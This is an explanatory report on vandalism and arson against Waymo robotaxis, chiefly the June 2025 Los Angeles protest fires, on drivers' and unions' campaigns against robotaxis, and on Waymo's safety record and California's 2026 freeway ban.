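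In 2024 Gazetteer SF could not find a reported case of anyone robbing or violently assaulting a robotaxi passenger. The worst injury that year was to a bystander. In July a man who had been blocking and taunting an occupied Waymo beat a disabled man who told him to let the car go, according to The Star's *Man brutally beats bystander after standoff with driverless car, US cops say* (2024). The victim fell and fractured his skull.

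In June 2025 someone shot and wounded two children in a Waymo in Santa Monica. The city's police chief said he did not know the motive, The Corsair reported. There is no sign that the shooter cared whether the car was a robotaxi. The Los Angeles County District Attorney charged a man with attempted murder, but the court suspended the case after his lawyers questioned whether he was mentally fit to stand trial.

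### How common are the attacks?

Nobody appears to publish a count of attacks on robotaxis. Waymo told The San Francisco Standard in 2024 that incidents like these were "exceedingly rare", but gave no number. Its cars made about 15 million trips in 2025, three times as many as the year before, so the number of attacks could have tripled without trips becoming more dangerous. The public evidence doesn't rule out 150 attacks that year, or one per 100,000 trips, but it also doesn't rule out 1,500, or one per 10,000.

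Miles are also a better measure than trips, because the cars attacked in Chinatown and Beverly Grove were empty. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, and Stumpf gives a total of more than 270 million by December 2026. More than a third of Waymo's driverless miles therefore date from 2026, so a rise in reported attacks that year would not be surprising.

Someone could count attacks by reading the official collision reports. The California DMV had received 915 of them by 9 January 2026, but its public list gives only the company and date of each. Two of the state's first six reports in 2018 described people attacking the cars, according to Transport Topics' *Humans Slapped and Shouted at Robot Cars*, but six reports are far too few to give a rate.

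For *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger read the descriptions of 977 incidents reported to the federal government between 2021 and 2024. They wanted to compare robotaxi crashes with those of human drivers, so they sorted the incidents by type of crash and left out those that were not crashes. A similar study of attacks would be harder now because the reporting threshold rose in June 2025. Companies previously had to report any physical contact with a car, but a man punching a window may no longer appear in the records.

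Romero's report of at least 21 attacks on Waymo's vans in Chandler over two years is the closest thing to a local count, but it is old. The vans were then driving about 25,000 miles a day in Arizona. Even if they drove that much for the whole two years, there was one attack about every 870,000 miles. Waymo now drives about 4 million miles a week, so the same rate would mean four or five attacks a week across the country. But Chandler was a single suburb with a few very angry residents, and nobody knows whether the present rate is higher or lower.

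It is unknown whether a robotaxi is more likely to be attacked now than it was in 2024. News reports can't settle the question, because a video of a crowd on a car's roof usually draws more attention than a slashed tyre. A single weekend of unrest can also distort the total. Mathews (2025) reports in *At least 6 Waymo autonomous vehicles have been vandalized amid anti-ICE protests* that people damaged at least six Waymos during the Los Angeles immigration protests of June 2025.

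## The burning of robotaxis in Los Angeles in June 2025

During protests against immigration raids, people damaged a number of Waymos, five of which burned in downtown Los Angeles on Sunday 8 June. Pictures of the flames spread worldwide within hours, and this became the best-known attack on robotaxis.

### Sunday afternoon on Los Angeles Street

Federal agents began the raids on Friday, and President Trump ordered the National Guard to intervene on Saturday. On Sunday thousands of people gathered in the Civic Center, the downtown government district. According to OODA Loop's *Waymo vehicles set on fire in downtown L.A. as protesters, police clash*, protesters spilled onto the 101 freeway at about 3:30 p.m., and highway patrol officers spent hours pushing them back. A group of demonstrators then descended on five Waymos lined up on Los Angeles Street.

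People smashed the robotaxis' windows, slashed their tyres, sprayed slogans on the bodywork and set cars alight, according to a Los Angeles Times account cited in *Why Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Became a Target of Protesters in Los Angeles* (de Guzman and Sutherland, 2025). Newser's *Waymo Suspends Downtown LA Service* reports that the cars' horns sounded together during the attack and that people threw rental scooters into the flames. Waymo told Mathews that passengers had already got out and that no rider or employee was hurt. Firefighters had put the fires out by 7 p.m., according to KFI AM 640's *Waymo Suspends Downtown LA Service After Self-Driving Cars Torched* (2025).

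Most of the graffiti was about Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). 404 Media's *Waymo Pauses Service in Downtown LA Neighborhood* (2025) describes several cars with "FUCK ICE" on the side. SiliconANGLE's *After cars destroyed in protests, Waymo suspends operations in parts of LA* (2025) reports another slogan, "Ppl over profit". None of the reported slogans mentions AI, Google or cameras.

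### How many cars, and what they were worth

News reports of the number of burned cars range from three to six. Gitlin (2025), in *Protesters summon, burn Waymo robotaxis in Los Angeles after ICE raids*, reports five vandalised cars, three of them on fire. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) counted at least four on fire that day, and CBS News' *Waymo suspends car service in downtown Los Angeles* (2025) describes the charred remains of five. These three counts are consistent if reporters counted at different times and all five cars eventually burned.

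The number six seems to cover a wider area and a longer period. A Waymo spokesperson told LAist that people had vandalised five cars over the weekend, but the company told Mathews that at least six had been damaged "in recent days". De Guzman and Sutherland also give at least six, for the whole county. The sixth car was probably damaged somewhere else or on another day. KFI's "about six" burning cars looks like a rough count of the same five.

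Reports also differ slightly on where the cars burned. *Waymo cars set on fire as Los Angeles immigration raids protests continue* (FOX 11 Los Angeles, 2025) puts the wrecks on Olvera Street, close to Los Angeles Street. *Waymo Robotaxis Torched in LA Protests* (Ticong, 2025) also lists Boyle Heights, a neighbourhood across the river, but the other accounts report no fire there.

Analysts valued each car, an electric Jaguar with Waymo's sensors added, at $150,000 to $200,000, which would make the five destroyed worth $750,000 to $1 million. Wccftech's *LA Protesters Just Destroyed Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars* gives a lower total of around $600,000, or $120,000 a car. Waymo would not tell Mathews what the damage had cost. The company had about 1,500 cars at the time, so it lost roughly one in 300.

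### Were the cars simply there?

Waymo told CBS News that it did not think anyone had intentionally targeted its cars, which "happened to be present during the protests". It also said it had no reason to believe the protests were related to Waymo. According to 9to5Google, the company added on 10 June that the cars were already in the area when the mood changed, and that it had "no reason to believe they were hailed" to be destroyed. Ticong reports that some of the cars had been dropping off passengers nearby.

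Waymo knows where its cars were and who had ordered them, so it is a good source on how they came to be on Los Angeles Street. It has no special knowledge of the attackers' motives, and it has a commercial reason to prefer explanations that don't involve hostility to its cars.

Other damage that day supports Waymo's explanation. People looted a sports shop, a T-Mobile shop and an Adidas shop, and set fire to a highway patrol car. Four months earlier, marchers leaving a protest at Los Angeles City Hall had vandalised a UPS truck and a Waymo on the same route, according to the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD, 2025). The marchers probably had no grievance against parcel delivery, so the damage to the Waymo need not reflect one against robotaxis.

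The cars' caution also made them easy to attack. NBC News' *Why Waymo cars became sitting ducks during the L.A. protests* points out that a Waymo will not drive at people who surround it. A taxi driver who saw an angry crowd coming would probably have turned round, so robotaxis may be the only taxis left on the street by the time a crowd starts breaking things. In that case, even a crowd with no opinion of Waymo would burn more robotaxis than other taxis.

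It is also easier to burn a car without guilt when no one is in it. "There is no human element to Waymo," the climate and labour organiser Elise Joshi wrote on X about the fires. Samuel Sinyangwe, a racial justice organiser, asked why people were calling the burning of "a robot car" terrorism while police were shooting rubber bullets at human beings. Neither claimed to have taken part in the burning.

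### Did protesters summon them?

The first reports said that protesters had ordered the cars through Waymo's app. Gitlin put this in his headline, and KFI wrote that people had summoned the cars to Los Angeles Street. This is plausible, since Riley Walz's stunt in San Francisco showed that people can fill a street with Waymos by ordering them all at once.

The claim that protesters summoned the Waymos to burn them has not held up well. Wccftech now says in its article that the cars were already in the protest area, and 9to5Google added Waymo's denial to its own. 404 Media said from the start that it did not know whether protesters had called the cars, ridden in them or found them there. Ordering a Waymo requires an account, so anyone who summoned one to burn it would have left a record with the company. Unless such a record appears, Waymo's denial is more credible than the claim.

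Protesters could still have used the cars as barricades without ordering them. De Guzman and Sutherland cite a Wall Street Journal report that people vandalised the cars partly to obstruct traffic. This fits what the crowd had been doing on the freeway earlier that afternoon, and a car with slashed tyres can block a street. But obstructing traffic doesn't explain why anyone burned the cars, which had already stopped.

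### Cameras and the police

Another explanation is that protesters saw the cars as a tool for police surveillance. Each Waymo has 29 cameras, and people protesting immigration raids had more reason than most to worry about who might see the video.

Police usually learn from a witness or another camera that a Waymo was near a crime scene, then send the company a demand for its footage. Waymo told 404 Media that it gives police nothing without "a valid legal request", usually a warrant, subpoena or court order. It said it checks that each request is lawful, narrows any that are too broad and sometimes refuses to hand over anything.

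There are several documented examples:

- A San Francisco police training document, which the magazine Vice obtained through a records request, told officers that self-driving cars could be useful for collecting video. IAPP's *San Francisco police obtain autonomous vehicle video footage* summarises it.
- In 2023 Bloomberg reported that police were increasingly relying on self-driving cars for video evidence.
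- By April 2025 the LAPD had obtained a Waymo's video of a human driver hitting a pedestrian and fleeing. It put the clip on YouTube to ask for help in finding the driver, with the label "Waymo Confidential Commercial Information" still on it, as 404 Media's *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car* describes.

Waymo's descriptions of its policy have varied. When Vice published the training document, Waymo and Cruise said they gave police video only in response to a warrant. Waymo's later statement also allows for subpoenas. A judge has to find good grounds before signing a warrant, but prosecutors and some government agencies, including ICE, can issue a subpoena without a judge. If a company refuses to comply, ICE has to go to court to enforce the subpoena. None of the requests listed above came from ICE.

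After the fires, Waymo's Tekedra Mawakana said the company would challenge, limit or reject requests without valid legal process. Techdirt's *Waymo Tells Cops* found this remarkable because Waymo's cars had just burned in the street and the company might have been expected to side with the police. But the policy covers only police requests. In San Mateo, south of San Francisco, Waymo itself contacted the police about two 15-year-old passengers who were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from the car, according to NPR's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns*.

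The fear of surveillance is therefore well founded, but there is much less evidence that it caused the fires. De Guzman and Sutherland found the idea among social media users, who described the cars as part of a "police surveillance state". 404 Media made the same connection but said it did not know why anyone had burned any particular car. Each car also had 29 cameras that could have filmed an attacker, which gave anyone afraid of being filmed a reason to stay away, though someone angry enough might not have cared.

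### Google's wealth, or AI

Adam Millard-Ball, who directs the Institute of Transportation Studies at the University of California, Los Angeles, told NBC News that people attack robotaxis as "a symbol of inequality in cities" and of the power of large technology companies. He said the cars' autonomy was not the reason, and pointed out that electric scooters, which are not autonomous, are sometimes targets too.

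"Ppl over profit" supports his view, as do the comments of an activist who spoke to the New York Times at the scene. SiliconANGLE quotes her as blaming the "tech industry's close ties to the Trump administration". Those ties give protesters against Trump's immigration policy a reason to dislike a car owned by Google's parent company. She also called driverless cars "devoid of humanity" and a risk to the community. It is not clear whether she damaged a car herself.

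SiliconANGLE goes further and suggests that this might be the first violence against "the rising tide of artificial intelligence" and its effect on jobs. Its evidence is the slogan about profit, which could equally be used against an oil company. The New Republic also argues, in *The Symbolic Power of Burning Waymo Robotaxis*, that the choice of driverless cars was deliberate. The best evidence for this view is the activist's remark about humanity, which refers to a taxi without a person in it. Nobody at the scene is on record as mentioning superintelligence, a pause in AI development or job losses from AI.

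There is no sign that PauseAI, Stop AI or any other extinction-risk group took part in the fires or claimed responsibility for them. Governor Gavin Newsom blamed "anarchists" and "insurgent groups" for the violence in general, and Trump spoke of "paid insurrectionists", but neither description suggests that AI campaigners were involved.

The explanations could all be true, because one person in a crowd may hate Google, another may fear cameras and several may just want to see a fire. It seems most likely that the cars were attacked because they happened to be there and could not get away, and that what they stood for made some people keener to attack them. Nobody has identified the attackers, so how much the symbolism mattered is guesswork. The slogans are the best evidence of their motives, and nearly all were about ICE.

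### Toxic smoke and a smaller service area

The LAPD warned people to keep away because burning lithium-ion batteries give off toxic gases, including hydrogen fluoride. At first, the authorities let the cars burn instead of sending in firefighters. Scientific American's *Thermal Runaway Explains Why Waymo Cars Burned So Completely* (2025) shows why this was sensible. Hydrogen fluoride is immediately dangerous to health above about 30 parts per million, and levels near other electric-car fires have peaked at 150 to 450. Putting out one of these battery fires can take 30,000 to 40,000 gallons of water, at least 40 times as much as a petrol-car fire.

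Protesters stood around the burning Waymos. There seem to be no published measurements of the air on Los Angeles Street, so nobody can say how much smoke they breathed in. Electric cars are dangerous once they are burning, but they are not unusually likely to catch fire. A Finnish study found that they do so less often per mile than petrol cars.

Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Halts LA Service After Cars Destroyed During Protests* (2025) reports that Waymo withdrew its cars from downtown Los Angeles on the advice of the police but kept operating elsewhere in the city. It also stopped serving parts of San Francisco, including the area around City Hall and sections of the Financial District, South of Market and the Mission District. Zoox, which was still testing its cars there, also pulled back from the protest areas.

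The San Francisco closures lasted longer than the protests that prompted them. Thousands of people demonstrated in the Mission on Monday 9 June, and NBC News found that Waymo's app still did not offer trips to parts of the neighbourhood that Friday, even during quiet morning hours. Uber and Lyft still served the area. The city had rerouted some buses at the height of the protests but soon restored them, and the local underground station had stayed open on Monday night.

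When Waymo stopped serving the Mission, a historically working-class and Latino area, some people on X accused it of "redlining", the old practice of denying home loans to mainly Black neighbourhoods. But Waymo also stopped serving part of the Financial District, so it was evidently avoiding protests rather than poor neighbourhoods. The better criticism is that it kept the restrictions for days after the streets had calmed down and published no map of them. Waymo said that it was acting "out of an abundance of caution" and that the changes were temporary.

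Waymo could reasonably have done all this even if it thought its cars merely happened to be in the way, because any car that won't drive through a crowd is at risk near a riot, whatever the crowd thinks of it. We therefore can't infer much from the withdrawal about whether Waymo privately believed that people were targeting its cars.

### San Francisco and Safe Street Rebel

Robotaxis suffered much less damage in San Francisco. Waymo told Mathews of one isolated case of vandalism there during the protests, while Gazetteer SF's *The robotaxis are scared* mentions more than one vandalised car. Police arrested 60 people in the city on Sunday night, and at least three officers were injured, according to Michigan Public (2025). The arrests came from clashes at a downtown protest in support of Los Angeles, and nothing connects them to a Waymo.

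Gazetteer SF asked Safe Street Rebel, the group behind the 2023 coning campaign, about the attacks. Austin, one of its organisers, said they made it "very clear that there's significant opposition or dissatisfaction to Waymos". Anne, another member, emphasised surveillance and called the cars "drones on the ground". She blamed the disorder on federal agents "breaking apart families" and on the local police, who she said were helping them. Neither said that the group had taken part.

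The fires are poor evidence that many people disliked Waymo, though Austin may be right that they did. Anne's explanation is hard to reconcile with his, because if the crowd was reacting to ICE, it may have burned the cars over something Waymo had not done. Safe Street Rebel had been complaining about transport and cameras for two years, so it was natural for its members to connect the fires to those complaints.

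### Convictions for that night, but not for the Waymos

Nobody had been arrested for the fires by Friday 13 June, when the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) took over the investigation. It sent its National Response Team to investigate a series of fires from the unrest with the city's police and fire departments (ATF, 2025). Kenneth Cooper, who runs the ATF's Los Angeles office, called the cause "quite obvious" and said the task was to find who was responsible.

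None of the cases described in two Los Angeles County District Attorney's Office announcements of protest-related charges involves a Waymo. *District Attorney Hochman Announces Additional Charges Filed in Connection to Immigration Protests* (2025), issued on 17 June, reported charges against 30 people. By 1 July the total had passed 40, according to *Additional Charges Filed in Connection to Immigration Protests* (2025). Both announcements describe only some of the cases, and the one arson charge among those described concerns a highway patrol car.

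Federal prosecutors also focused on attacks on officers. The Justice Department's *10 Arrested on Federal Complaints Charging Them with Committing Violence Against Officers*, from October 2025, covers 12 defendants and three incidents, none of which was the burning of the Waymos. At the time, the FBI was still looking for other people in connection with civil disorder and arson at the protests, and was offering up to $10,000 for information.

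By the end of April 2026, six men had pleaded guilty to federal crimes committed on the evening of 8 June 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Six California Men Plead Guilty to Federal Charges* (2026). All six cases involved attacks on highway patrol officers whom the crowd had trapped beneath a freeway overpass, a short walk from the burning taxis. One of the men, Ismael Vega, was later sentenced to more than three years in prison and ordered to pay $253,415 (Justice Department, 2026). The convictions came from the same protest, but they don't show who burned the Waymos or why.

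Authorities do not appear to have announced any charges or convictions for the Waymo fires. In the highway patrol case, investigators had footage and photographs of people throwing things at the officers. They may have similar images from Los Angeles Street, where each of the five cars carried 29 cameras, but images of masked people would not be enough by themselves to identify them.

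## Drivers' protests against Waymo and the part played by Stop AI

Drivers who expect to lose work to robotaxis protest lawfully, give reporters their names and file comments with the state, whereas nobody knows who burned the Waymos in Los Angeles. One of the drivers' rallies, in January 2026, is the only known protest against robotaxis to which an extinction-risk group has lent its name.

### Two rallies in January

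On Friday 9 January about two dozen Uber and Lyft drivers and supporters stood outside the San Francisco offices of the California Public Utilities Commission, which was meeting to consider further rules for robotaxis. A steady stream of Waymos drove past them, the Associated Press (2026) reported. The California Gig Workers Union wanted the cars off the streets until someone dealt with its safety concerns. Joseph Augusto, who drives for both companies, said he had nothing against technology but thought Waymo should have to meet the same standards as drivers. The previous September, police in San Bruno had been unable to ticket a Waymo for an illegal U-turn because it had no driver. (Since July 2026 a state law has let police send the company a notice of noncompliance instead.)

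The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance took part in the proceedings inside. The next month, Gruberg (2026) complained on the alliance's behalf in *Reply Comments on Email Ruling Providing Questions for Prehearing Conference* that Waymo's answers about a December power cut "fall short".

The second rally took place on Wednesday 14 January outside a Waymo depot in the Bayview neighbourhood. Local News Matters' *Waymo has got to go* (2026) describes a "small group" from several organisations at the exit of a fenced car park. Steve Zeltzer, of the United Front Committee for a Labor Party, demanded that Waymo halt all activities in the city. He feared that an earthquake would knock out communications and leave the cars blocking the roads. Mark Gruberg, a taxi driver since 1983, talked mainly about work. He said drivers of cabs, trucks and buses were all "in the crosshairs", and imagined the machines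 eventually deciding, "We don't need those stinking people." Of the remarks reported from the rally, this one about jobs came closest to a warning about AI taking over.

The notice for the depot rally listed Stop AI as an endorser alongside the Taxi Workers Alliance. Stop AI's leader may also have attended. A photograph shows Zeltzer and Gruberg with a man identified in the caption as Matthew "Yakko" Paul. A week later, KALW's *Finding faith in the fight against artificial super intelligence* (2026) profiled Matthew Hall, "also known as Yakko", as the leader of Stop AI. The surnames differ, but this is probably the same man, given the shared first name and nickname and the involvement in protests against technology in San Francisco that month.

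If it was Hall, nobody seems to have recorded what he said. Local News Matters does not quote him or mention Stop AI, and KALW's profile discusses Catholicism and superintelligence but not Waymo. There is no known statement from Stop AI explaining its endorsement.

Stop AI wants a permanent ban on AGI and superintelligence. Waymo's robotaxis are neither, but the group was already appealing to people's fears about work. Its 2025 appeal, reproduced in *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*, accused OpenAI of threatening "our jobs, our lives, and our loved ones' lives", listing jobs first. That message made taxi drivers natural allies, and Stop AI gave up very little by endorsing their rally.

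### Do "AI doomers" attack robotaxis?

No one is known to have attacked a robotaxi out of fear that AI will cause human extinction. Neither PauseAI nor Stop AI is known to have organised such an attack, or to have taken any action over robotaxis apart from the depot rally.

The suspicion isn't absurd, though. Stop AI's members break the law for their cause, and the group endorsed a rally whose speakers wanted Waymo out of San Francisco. PauseAI has protested at Google DeepMind, Waymo's sister company. If the allegations against Daniel Moreno-Gama are true, his case shows that a person on the edge of the movement can turn to violence without any group's help.

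Stop AI's members have broken the law at the doors of AI companies in daylight and waited for the police, whereas people who attack robotaxis usually run away. PauseAI forbids its volunteers to damage property. On 17 September 2026, dozens of people marched with Stop the AI Race from OpenAI's offices to Anthropic's and then to City Hall, where they asked the city to declare an AI state of emergency. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) says that they chalked "Extinction is on the table" on the pavement and passed a Waymo on the way, and it reports no attack on the car.

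Some people who worry about extinction like robotaxis. In the LessWrong post *Self driving interview*, Katja says she wants to avoid giving power to AI agents, which she thinks have a decent chance of ruining humanity. She is happy to ride in a Waymo because its software is "narrow" and, as she understands it, good self-driving doesn't require the risky kind of AI. She isn't sure about this, and admits that she also prefers a car without a stranger in it.

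Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, gives her view some support. He says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that deploying driverless cars safely at scale takes more than better AI. Newer rivals hope better AI will be enough. If they end up running their cars on general-purpose models, activists who want to stop those models will have more reason to care about robotaxis.

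The evidence is limited because most attackers were never identified. Among the best-documented individual attackers, only three gave a reason: two men in Chandler, Arizona, who feared that the cars would kill someone, and a man in San Francisco who was furious at passengers for giving money to a robot. Even if one attacker in ten were motivated by fear of extinction, there would be a 73% chance that none of those three was. Small protests can also go unreported, and it is hard to tell what a masked person in a crowd believes.

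People who blame the "AI doomer" movement for these attacks can't cite a documented case of a member attacking a Waymo, although the record doesn't rule one out. Where the attackers' motives are known, they concern particular cars, companies or police forces.

Drivers and their allies are not known to have attacked the cars either, though some have tried to explain why others do. In 2024 a coalition of residents, trade unionists and safety advocates rallied in San Francisco's Chinatown after a crowd burned a Waymo there. According to NBC Bay Area's *Activists in San Francisco demand governor shut down self-driving cars*, the coalition was outraged by the burning but said it reflected the city's "anger and disgust" at self-driving cars.

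### What drivers stand to lose

By November 2025 Waymo was giving more than a million rides a month in the Bay Area and Los Angeles County, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). If a full-time driver gives 20 rides a day for 22 days a month, or 440 rides, Waymo was doing the work of roughly 2,300 drivers. Some of its passengers would otherwise have taken a bus, driven themselves or stayed at home, so the number of jobs lost was probably lower. But drivers who keep their jobs can still lose income because there are fewer fares for each of them.

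A union of Uber and Lyft drivers in Atlanta says Waymo's robotaxis are already lowering drivers' pay (Landymore, 2026, *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*). Passengers there hail Waymos through Uber's app, so Uber decides whether a driver or a robotaxi gets the fare. The union's complaint is plausible, but drivers' pay also depends on how many other drivers are working and how much of each fare Uber keeps. Comparing Atlanta with similar cities that have no robotaxis would help separate these causes.

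On 22 January 2026, before Waymo had started carrying passengers in San Diego, taxi workers persuaded the board of the local transit agency to pass a resolution against expanding driverless services. The City of San Diego's statement welcoming the vote, *MTS Board Passes Resolution to Push Back on Driverless Vehicle Expansion* (2026), says that profit must not come "at the expense of people's livelihoods" and that its supporters are "not anti-technology". Waymo still expanded to San Diego that August, because its permits come from the state.

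Disabled people disagree with some of what the drivers say on their behalf. Gruberg told the depot rally that disabled passengers are far better off with a human driver. Tony Stephens of the American Foundation for the Blind replied that human drivers have illegally discriminated against blind people, with or without guide dogs, and that it was "impossible to describe" the independence a robotaxi gave him. Waymos can't help passengers to the door as a good driver can, but they spare people with guide dogs the risk of a driver refusing to take them.

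### The blackout, the pets and the school buses

On 20 December 2025 a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymos stopped in the streets. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car will sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it can go. That evening too many cars sent requests at once. *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the cars stalled because they could not reach a human. Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day without trouble. Even if that is true, a few dozen stuck cars are enough to block a fire engine, and a support team that can handle an ordinary evening may be overwhelmed in an emergency, when the city most needs clear roads.

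A similar jam formed on 4 July 2026, when a line of Waymos waited behind a disabled one instead of driving round it. The queue of human drivers behind them stretched into the Presidio, a large park. The same night, an empty Waymo caught fire after driving over a lit firework. Nobody is reported to have attacked it, so a picture of a burning robotaxi is not by itself evidence of an attack.

Unions based their main argument against Waymo that spring on the blackout. In March, the Teamsters (2026), who represent many truck and delivery drivers, rallied outside City Hall with the firefighters' union and Service Employees International Union Local 1021, which represents city workers. Theresa Rutherford, president of Local 1021, said that Waymos had blocked emergency vehicles and then become unresponsive, and that in medicine the first hour matters most for saving lives.

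Opponents also cite harm to animals. In October 2025 a Waymo ran over Kit Kat, a cat well known in the Mission District. Jackie Fielder, a city supervisor, responded by proposing that the state let voters in each county decide whether to allow driverless cars. At the March rally Kayla Craig, whose mother is an officer of Local 1021, said that a Waymo had killed her dog, Leo. According to SEIU 1021's *Uber and Lyft drivers join freight delivery and San Francisco city*, she asked why anyone should trust the cars around children if they could fail to detect a dog.

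Human drivers kill a great many cats and dogs, so two deaths are little evidence of which kind of driver is more dangerous. Craig's question about children is fair, though, and Waymo claims 92% fewer crashes that injure a pedestrian than human drivers would have. That figure is reassuring about people, but it doesn't count animals small enough to be under the car.

The school-bus cases are more damaging to Waymo because they show a repeated mistake. In September 2025 one of its cars in Atlanta drove round a stopped school bus that had its lights flashing and its stop signs out. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Waymo's Tekedra Mawakana called this an "edge case", meaning a rare situation that engineers struggle to foresee. But the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 such violations by Waymos that autumn, several of them after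 the company had updated its software to prevent them. In December Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles, which for robotaxis usually means installing new software across the whole fleet. Because every Waymo runs much the same software, a mistake by one car can be repeated in every city, unlike a mistake by a single human driver.

### How good is Waymo's crash record?

Waymo says it has far fewer crashes than human drivers, and the gap it claims has grown over time. In November 2025 it claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries. In June 2026 one of its product directors spoke of 13 times fewer serious accidents, or 92% fewer (The Straits Times, *Race for robotaxi market arrives in London*). By November the company was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with any injury (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

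A 2025 study by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, published in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, illustrates the method behind such figures. They counted all the crashes Waymo's cars had over 56.7 million miles with no one at the wheel, whoever was at fault. They used police records and mileage estimates from the same areas to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. Their two main adjustments were to raise the human figure, because people don't report every crash to the police, and to give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than this benchmark, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians.

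The adjustments are reasonable, but the first one, for unreported crashes, matters a good deal. American road-safety officials estimate that police never hear of about a third of crashes with injuries, so Kusano and colleagues have to multiply the recorded figure for human drivers by about 1.5. Without that adjustment, which is the most debatable part of Waymo's benchmark, an 82% reduction in injury crashes would shrink to about 73%, which is still large.

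A second study, from 2024, used insurance claims instead of police records. Luigi Di Lillo of the insurer Swiss Re and his co-authors, some of them from Waymo, found two injury claims over 25.3 million miles, compared with the 26 they would have expected from human drivers. Waymo also had about 90% fewer injury claims than people driving recent cars, which have better brakes and warning systems, so its advantage is not only due to comparison with older cars.

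One better objection is that the average for human drivers includes drunk and exhausted people, so beating it doesn't prove that a Waymo is safer than a sober taxi driver who knows the city. Another is that Waymo's staff contributed to both studies, although other researchers can check many of the crash reports. A third is that a stalled car that delays an ambulance for ten minutes may cause a death that neither study would count, because the car hit nobody. Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, told CBS News that self-driving cars should be held to "a higher standard" than people.

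It is also too early to be confident about deaths, which are much rarer than injuries. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Waymo had driven about that far by December 2026, but not without a death. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone. The Waymo was not to blame, but a comparison that ignores fault has to include the crash. Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, or about three over the distance Waymo has driven, so a difference of one or two deaths either way could easily be luck.

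Kusano's figures also come from city streets, because Waymo did not offer freeway rides to the public until November 2025, so they do not show that its cars could handle a freeway.

### Why California took Waymo off its freeways

In November 2025, Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, and on 21 November the DMV let it operate throughout the Bay Area, in Sacramento and across nearly all of Southern California. Dave Cortese, a state senator who wanted cities to have more say, had warned that month that the company was "risking the ultimate tragedy" by growing so fast.

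Waymo voluntarily stopped its freeway rides in May 2026 because its cars kept driving into closed construction zones. In June it recalled 3,800 vehicles and told federal regulators about more than a dozen such incidents. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that the company returned to the freeways in July. The fix did not fully work. On 5 November three Waymos entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

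The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November. DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered areas where people were working (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo said that nobody had been hurt on Route 101 and suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. It can return to California's freeways once it satisfies the DMV that it has fixed the problem. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, pointed out in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) that Waymo will lose much of its airport business in the meantime. He welcomed the order as firmer than any previous action by regulators. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, thought the cars were still safer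 than human drivers but often failed to interpret context correctly.

The cars' own failures are enough to explain the DMV's order. The drivers had protested about jobs, blackouts and local control, but the DMV acted on construction zones, which had hardly come up at their rallies. Public attention may have sped up the order, since millions of people could watch the video of the Waymo and the highway patrol, but people did not have to belong to a campaign to share it. Waymo also expanded into new parts of California between the January rallies and the order, which suggests that the drivers had little influence on the state.

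The drivers' protests may have had slightly more influence on San Francisco. In March the city's supervisors made Waymo testify about the blackout while the unions rallied outside. But Supervisor Bilal Mahmood had called for that hearing within two days of the power cut, before either January rally. Mayor Daniel Lurie had welcomed robotaxis onto Market Street in 2025, but in July, after a traffic jam on the Fourth, he asked the state for stricter standards during emergencies and big events, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). A climate campaigner, Hatlestad, quotes his demand to robotaxi companies as "Prove it before you deploy it." Drivers had been asking for much the same thing, but Lurie was responding to the traffic jam, which had affected his voters.

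Hatlestad wants the state to go further and make Waymo publish where its cars stop and for how long, which the company tells regulators but has marked as confidential. She also wants a fee on empty miles, because Waymo's cars had no passenger for nearly half of the 121 million miles they drove in California over 18 months. These measures would help the public judge the complaints about blocked streets, but they would not save many drivers' jobs.

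### A human in every car

The unions' most direct response to job losses is to back laws requiring a human operator in self-driving vehicles. California's legislature passed Teamsters-backed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained operator in heavy self-driving trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. In Massachusetts, the Teamsters have supported a bill with a similar requirement that would also cover robotaxis. Drivers' unions rallied against Waymo in Cambridge in October 2026, and several groups warned a transportation committee about the economic and safety risks, according to *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo* (Petersen, 2026).

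In many of the cases above, a human operator could have driven through a dark junction, made way for an ambulance or stopped for a school bus. But operators who have nothing to do for hours stop paying attention. The Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe in 2018 had a backup driver on board, and investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone.

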